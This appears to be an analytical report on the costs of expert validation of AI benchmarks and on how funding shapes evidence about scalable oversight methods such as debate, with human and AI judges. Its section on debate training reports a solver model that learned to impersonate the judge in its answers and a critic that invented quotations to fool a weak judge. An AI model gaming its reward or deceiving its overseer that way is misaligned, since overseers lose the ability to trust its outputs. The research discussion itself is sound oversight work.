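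Expensive questions do not always justify more validators. If a mathematics problem costs $500 to write and takes five hours to solve at $100 an hour, the formula gives √2, or about 1.4, validators per question. One or two are enough to estimate average accuracy, although they may miss many wrong answer keys.

The formula also assumes that different people validate each question, which is rarely true. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives an extreme example from ratings of emojis chosen by AI models. With three annotators, the ranking could not reach a reliability of 0.8 however many sentences were added, but with 27 annotators the existing 290 sentences would be enough. Removing either of two annotators changed which model came first. Validators who check answers to physics problems presumably differ less than people who judge emojis.

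The same calculation applies to human judges, with the tutorial and tests as the fixed cost. With the times and pay from the chat experiment and a correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers, the best number of questions per person is about ten. The table shows the cost of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups on a fixed set of questions with 80% power, when accuracy is near 60%.

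| Questions per person | People per group | Pay per person | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | £12 | £36,000 |
| 4 | 430 | £18 | £16,000 |
| 10 | 220 | £30 | £13,000 |
| 48 | 105 | £107 | £23,000 |

### When each question's score matters

A team that wants to label individual questions as easy or hard needs many more validators per question than the formula gives. Suppose 70% of experts can answer a question. With three validators, there is a 22% chance that most of them get it wrong and the question looks harder than it is. The chance is still 10% with nine validators and falls to 5% with 15. At the prices above, 15 validators would raise the cost of a question from $500 to $1,800, and $60,000 would buy only 33 questions.

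Studies of the trade-off between more items and more ratings per item reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Homan, Korn and colleagues simulated comparisons between AI models using data on toxic and offensive language in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024). For many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item were too few. With a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could make results more reproducible than spreading them over more items. But the ratings were subjective, and they treated the full range of opinion on each item as the truth that a model should match.

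*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the opposite for ranking translation systems. One rating for each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings for half as many documents. Messing likewise found that on MMLU, asking a model each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best allocation of the same number of calls. Most of the variance there came from differences between questions.

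Pandita and colleagues found both patterns in one study. When they scored models against the majority opinion on toxic comments, the smallest sufficient budget used one rating per comment. When they compared the whole spread of opinion about the safety of AI conversations, it used 40 to 100 ratings per conversation. Most expert-validated questions have a single correct answer, so collecting more questions is better for measuring average accuracy. More ratings per question are better for contested material, such as the Lojban sentences on which experts disagreed.

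### Validating in stages

Teams can save money by paying for another opinion only when the earlier ones leave doubt. In Adversarial MedQA, a question was selected if one reviewer's answer matched the key, so the lead clinician's answers alone qualified 166 questions. Sending only the other 153 to a second reviewer would have selected the same 222 questions and saved about 80 hours.

This would also have distorted the measurement of difficulty. The second reviewers in Recchia and colleagues' study matched the key on 54% of all questions, but on only 37% of those the lead clinician had missed. A team could fix this by also sending a random quarter of the passed questions to a second reviewer and counting each of those answers four times. The extra reviews would take about 20 hours, so the team would still save 60 hours.

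Staged validation also misses errors when the first reviewers make the same mistake as the answer key, because no dispute arises. An AI-assisted first stage has a similar weakness if humans check only what it flags. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath had flagged a third of the problems by May, but the final error rate was 42%. Either the later review found errors in other problems, or it also fixed less serious errors. Checking a random sample of the unflagged problems would show how many errors such a review misses.

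Another approach is to collect more answers where they are likely to vary most. *ProfBench* (2025), a test of professional knowledge, first measured how much AI models' scores varied on each task, then gave more attempts to the tasks with more variable scores. This lowered the variance of the overall score at every budget tried. The approach is harder with experts, because a pilot large enough to measure each question's variance would use up much of the budget.

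*Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) applies this principle to records that experts annotate in stages. The probability of paying for each annotation should be proportional to the standard deviation of its contribution to the estimate. A poor guess at that standard deviation wastes money but does not bias the result, because the analysis corrects for the probability that each annotation was bought.

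### Auditing a random sample

Auditing a random sample can estimate how many answer keys are wrong for much less money than checking them all. Suppose 15% of 2,500 keys are wrong and each check costs $100. Checking 200 questions costs $20,000 instead of $250,000, and gives an estimate within about 5 percentage points of the true error rate. If auditors check 100 questions and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%.

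The audit still leaves most of the errors in place. In this example, it would find about 30 wrong keys and miss about 345. A team can find more of them by checking every question that a model fails and a random tenth of those it answers correctly. The team can still estimate the error rate correctly if it counts each question in the random sample ten times.

### Combining model labels with expert labels

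Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of expert labels to correct a large set of cheap model labels. Its simplest form is

estimate = average model label on the large set + average of (expert label − model label) on the small set

Suppose a team wants to know what share of AI-written solutions are correct. A model labels 2,000 solutions and marks 65% as correct. Experts and the model both label another 200. The model marks 15 of these as correct that the experts mark as incorrect, and five the other way round. This is a net overcount of 10 in 200, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 60%. The standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 from the 200 expert labels alone. Experts would have to label about 400 solutions to reach the same precision without the model, so at $100 per label the method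 saves about $20,000.

The saving depends on how well the model agrees with the experts. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If a model agreed with experts on 66% of the solutions in the example, the simple formula would give a standard error of about 4.3 points, which is larger than the standard error from the expert labels alone. A refined version gives less weight to weak model labels, but would reduce the variance by only about 8%.

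The experts must also label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. If they defer to the model, as clinicians may have done with GPT-4, the correction will be too small. The correction applies to the average, so it does not show which individual labels are wrong.

*AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators entirely, recommends at least 100 human-labelled items, because models that passed with 300 usually passed with about 100. A hundred items may be enough for that yes-or-no decision, but not for measuring a small bias. If a model and the experts disagree on 10% of 100 items, the standard error of the model's average bias is about 3 percentage points.

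Prediction-powered inference reduces expert labeling the most on questions that models can already judge well. Model labels are likely to be less accurate on questions hard enough to be useful for oversight research, so experts will have to label more of them.

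## How limited funding shapes the evidence on scalable oversight

In a demanding test of an oversight method, people without specialist training would judge open-ended work in a difficult field, and paid experts would establish which judgements were right. No published experiment appears to have done all of this. Researchers often hide a text from the judge instead of finding questions beyond the judge's training. They usually have the judge choose between two answers instead of assessing open-ended work, and many now use AI models as judges instead of people. All three substitutes save money, but researchers have seldom cited cost as the reason.

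### What researchers say about cost

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) replaced human judges with AI models "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". They also list faster iteration as an advantage of BoolQ, one of their reading tests, because its articles are short.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia et al.) attributes the field's focus on right-or-wrong verdicts to cost, since accurate labels for errors in long arguments are "expensive and time-consuming to produce". The paper is explaining other teams' choices, and those teams may also have preferred verdicts because verdicts are easier to analyse.

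Poor answer keys also limit the choice of questions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. In a related post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team reports abandoning datasets such as BigCodeBench and APPS because too many labels were wrong. The team found others, including HumanEval+, too easy for its models. It improved the labels of one mathematics dataset, so with more money for checking it could perhaps have corrected other datasets enough to use them.

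The last two studies in the main set trained models to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used debates about stories, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems. The table lists each study's funder or the researchers' institution. Its last column gives the approximate time between the public release of the models that argued or advised and the paper's first appearance.

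| Experiment | Funder or institution | Judges | Questions | Who or what checked the answers | Age of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Anthropic | People | MMLU and QuALITY | The datasets' makers | Unreleased |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | New York University | People | QuALITY | The dataset's readers | 8 months (some debaters were people) |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | University College London, Anthropic and others | People and AI | QuALITY | The dataset's readers | 3 months |
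| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Google DeepMind | AI | Nine tasks from existing datasets | The datasets' makers | 5 months |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | New York University | AI | QuALITY | The dataset's readers | 5 months |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | Open Philanthropy | People | Law, medicine and Lojban | Experts in each subject | 2 years |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Coefficient Giving | AI | Programming and grid puzzles | Test cases and fixed solutions | 3 to 9 months |
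| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Google DeepMind | AI | Private mathematics dataset | Reference answers | Over 1 year |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | A Brazilian AI governance centre and the Kairos Pathfinder Program | People and AI | Statements by the researchers | The researchers | 11 months |

The trials with the most expert checking used the oldest models, probably because experts had reviewed GPT-4's suggestions as well as the questions, so a newer model would have required another round of reviews. The models' age matters because people in the chat experiment often succeeded by catching the model in a contradiction. Recchia and colleagues warn that this strategy would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or is wrong in a consistent way.

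### Hidden text in place of missing expertise

In a typical debate experiment on the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, the judge sees only the passages that the debaters quote, and software often checks that each quotation is genuine. The researcher doesn't need specialists to establish the correct answers, because ordinary readers have already done so.

However, lacking a text is different from lacking expertise. A judge who has not read a story can understand the decisive passage once a debater quotes it, whereas a judge without medical training can read an entire argument about surgery and still miss the error.

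Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that this difference matters. When the judge could not see the article, debate produced more accurate verdicts than the judge answering alone, but no more accurate than those of a judge who had the article. When the debaters had no extra information and the judge was somewhat weaker than they were, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Elasky and colleagues also conclude that some of the gains on QuALITY come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

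Hiding the text doesn't guarantee a positive result. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people judge one-turn and two-turn debates on QuALITY and found no significant improvement. The later successes used longer exchanges and, in Michael and colleagues' case, skilled human debaters. Michael and colleagues call their experiment a proxy and caution that debate may work differently on questions that draw on much more scientific knowledge, or when judges start with strong opinions.

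The design does have the advantage of keeping the judge's own knowledge out of the result. Without that separation, the five commercial models that served as judges in Carro and colleagues' trial chose the true statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, so debate had little room to help them.

### Two options in place of open-ended work

Two-choice questions are cheap to score, and a consultant assigned to argue for one of the answers is wrong exactly 50% of the time. Kenton and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions to this format by keeping the correct answer and picking one wrong option at random. This probably made many of the questions easier, because if a question has three wrong options, the most tempting one is kept only a third of the time.

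Judges can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one *FindTheFlaws* test, a programmer judged arguments about whether a piece of code worked. The programmer was right about 92% of the arguments, but correctly described the fault in only 60% of the flawed ones. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 90% and 60% on the same two measures. When a flawed argument had reached the right conclusion, the programmer's description matched the recorded fault only 26% of the time. An AI model compared the descriptions with the recorded faults, so some of the mismatches may be differences in wording.

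When researchers fix the two answers in advance, they also cannot observe a possible failure of debate itself. In open-ended work, the AI system chooses what to propose, and debate may reward it for choosing an answer that is easy to defend. Recchia and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word in a document. A model may identify the most likely word from patterns it cannot explain, but give a less likely word that it can justify.

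In the two 2026 debate studies from Elasky's team and Google DeepMind, the model wrote its own solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. This is closer to real use, but the researchers could do it cheaply only because software could check the answers, which limited them to mathematics, programming and logic. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their findings extend to work that software cannot check.

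### AI judges in place of people

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiment was far larger than any human trial, with nine tasks of 128 questions each and about five million calls to AI models. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the arguments, and four models of varying strength judged them. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but its results against direct answering were mixed, as described above.

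They also let the AI choose which answer to argue for. In open consultancy, judges were equally persuaded by right and wrong choices. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. If developers trained a model on such verdicts, debate would be less likely than consultancy to reinforce the model's mistakes.

Collecting one human verdict per question for each method would have required about 6,100 verdicts. At the rates in Recchia and colleagues' trials, these would have cost £28,000 for short chats or $107,000 for 20-minute web searches. Google could afford either, so speed may have mattered more than price. Repeating the many variations the team tried would have cost several times as much.

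The results for each task remain imprecise despite the five million calls, because more calls do not compensate for having few questions. If two methods differ on 20% of questions, as assumed earlier, the minimum detectable effect with 128 questions is about 11 points. Pooling the five text tasks in which no information is hidden lowers it to about 5 points. A "small or no advantage" on one task is therefore compatible with a useful gain.

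AI judges probably do not behave like people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are poorly prepared to judge debates because developers train them mainly to answer questions. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described an earlier study in which an AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

It can also be unclear why an AI judge does well. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that more capable judges did better on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder as the models improved, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. The result may therefore be less encouraging for oversight than it seems.

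Carro and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of human and AI judges, because they showed debates on the same statements to both. They analysed more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges. Debate improved human accuracy, as described earlier, but among the commercial models it significantly helped only GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, which was not quite significant, and from 72% to 48% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B.

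The paper's title is too sweeping in saying that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate. In a second set of experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, gains similar to the 10 points for all the human judges combined. The other three commercial models barely changed.

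These instructions imitate belief imperfectly, since the researchers also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. Still, the results varied so much between models that success or failure with one AI judge is weak evidence of how another would perform, and weaker evidence of how people would.

### Training models through debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments have tested models not trained to debate. Training changes the problem because, in reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and adjusts to earn higher scores. If an AI judge gives the scores, the model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of answering correctly, which is called reward hacking.

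In the 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues had one copy of a Gemini model solve mathematics problems and another copy criticise the solutions. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, acted as judge and voted eight times on whether each answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. A comparison group used the solver and judge without a critic.

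Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and was doing so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but then held steady. That stability is the more important result, because developers who don't know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

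Debate also reached a slightly higher peak, 74.7% against 72.6% on new problems. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. That percentage is uncertain because it is based on one training run with the correct answers, three without a critic and four with debate. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Training runs are expensive, which may explain why there were so few.

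The result also depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably exploit the judge by default unless researchers restrict them. They discuss a similar experiment by another group that raised the solver's accuracy but also taught the critic to mislead the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their own judge, the critic began to invent quotations, and the judge often believed them. Nobody has shown whether human judges would be harder to fool.

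Elasky and colleagues did not train their models, but they used a more demanding baseline, open consultancy. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. It made no clear difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. With only five pairings, they treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

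The next table separates the evidence from people and from AI judges.

| Claim | Trials with people | Experiments with AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate beats assigned consultancy when the judge cannot see the text | Yes, in two trials | Yes |
| Debate beats assigned consultancy when nothing is hidden | Unclear | Mixed |
| Debate improves on the judge's own answer when nothing is hidden | Yes, in one trial | Mixed |
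| Debate beats open consultancy | No clear benefit from a short version | Yes, in three of five pairings |
| Training with debate reduces reward hacking | Not tested | Yes, in mathematics |

### Who pays, and what they might gain

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded both of Recchia and colleagues' projects and later supported Elasky and colleagues. It paid for human trials that found no overall benefit and for an AI-judge study with partly positive results. This mix gives no sign that the funder prefers positive findings, but its role in all these projects means that its priorities have a large influence on a small field.

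Google DeepMind's researchers tested their employer's models. The results in their 2024 paper were not especially favorable to debate, and the datasets were public. The training study used a private dataset and a private training algorithm, so outsiders can test the general idea but cannot repeat the experiment exactly. Carro and colleagues received free credits for Anthropic's models, which may have influenced their choice of Claude as debater and as the most frequently used AI judge. The results for that judge were poor, and the team published its data and code.

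Commercial interests are easier to see in the datasets. Scale AI, which co-produced *Humanity's Last Exam*, sells expert-made data to AI developers and benefits when a test shows that models still fall short of experts. *HLE-Verified* has 35 authors, all of whom work for Alibaba, including ten on the team that builds its Qwen models. Revising an answer key can change how those models compare with their competitors. There is no evidence that Zhai and colleagues favoured Qwen. They released the revised questions, so outsiders could check whether the revisions turned more wrong answers into right ones for Qwen than for other companies' models.

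FrontierMath is the clearest case of late disclosure. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's original core of 300 problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI made the funding public only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the funding. Epoch AI said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure, that it should have negotiated harder for openness, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Readers of the first results could not take the conflict of interest into account, though none of this shows that o3's score was wrong.

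Nobody knows how many oversight experiments have gone unpublished. Published null or mixed results include Parrish and colleagues' two studies, Recchia and colleagues' trials and the 2024 Google DeepMind paper. Kenton and colleagues also describe several techniques that failed in their training study. Unreported failures are probably more common with AI judges, because a team can abandon a cheap experiment that took an afternoon but will usually want to publish a trial that took months. This is an inference from the costs. Only public registration of planned experiments would allow a proper count.

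Independent replications are also scarce. The two debate trials on QuALITY partly support each other, but no one has published a replication of the human trials by Recchia and colleagues or by Carro and colleagues.

### Money for trials with people

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund, in July 2025, offering grants of up to £1 million. The fund's priorities include cognitive science, and it has suggested studying groups of judges in debate. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution, which helped bring the fund to £27 million. Open Philanthropy issued a call for proposals in February 2025, through which it planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research. Both programmes cover many topics, so these totals do not show how much money reaches trials with human judges. AI companies do not usually publish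 what they spend on such trials.

Writing and validating new questions can cost more than paying participants. Under the assumptions used earlier, a trial of short chats that could detect a 5-point difference on a fixed set of questions would cost about £13,000 in pay. Detecting the same difference with an AI judge would take 630 questions when both methods answer the same ones. Writing that many new questions at $300 each, with two $100 validations per question, would cost $315,000. Using AI judges would therefore save only a small part of the total if researchers also wanted new expert-validated questions. Pay is a larger expense for long research tasks, and it exceeded $100,000 in the web-search trial.

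### The case for cheap studies

Cheap experiments can show which ideas are worth testing on people. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate and that rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that changing the number of turns had little effect. A team planning a human trial could reasonably start with one critique and spend the savings on more participants. The finding may not hold everywhere, since a rebuttal helped the weakened judge in the 2026 training study.

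Kenton and colleagues argue that developers may well use one generation of models to judge the next. If so, an experiment with AI judges tests the system developers would use, not a substitute for it. People could not easily give every verdict in a training run. If a run needed 100,000 verdicts at the chat trial's rate of about £4.50 each, they would cost about £450,000, and training would have to pause while people gave them. Human trials would still be useful for checking whether informed people would accept the AI judge's verdicts.

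More money also wouldn't fix a biased design. Recruiting 5,000 people instead of 500 for Carro and colleagues' trial would not show whether debate made people more accurate or just more willing to believe in new technology. Adding a few made-up technologies, as suggested earlier, would help tell these apart and cost very little.

Reanalysing old data can cost even less. Recchia and colleagues obtained the records of Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment and found that, on the factual questions from MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model, perhaps because harder questions led to longer conversations. The pattern also fits a simple strategy in which participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. That strategy would raise scores without anyone detecting the model's mistakes, but it will work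 less well as models become able to answer nearly every question that their judges can.
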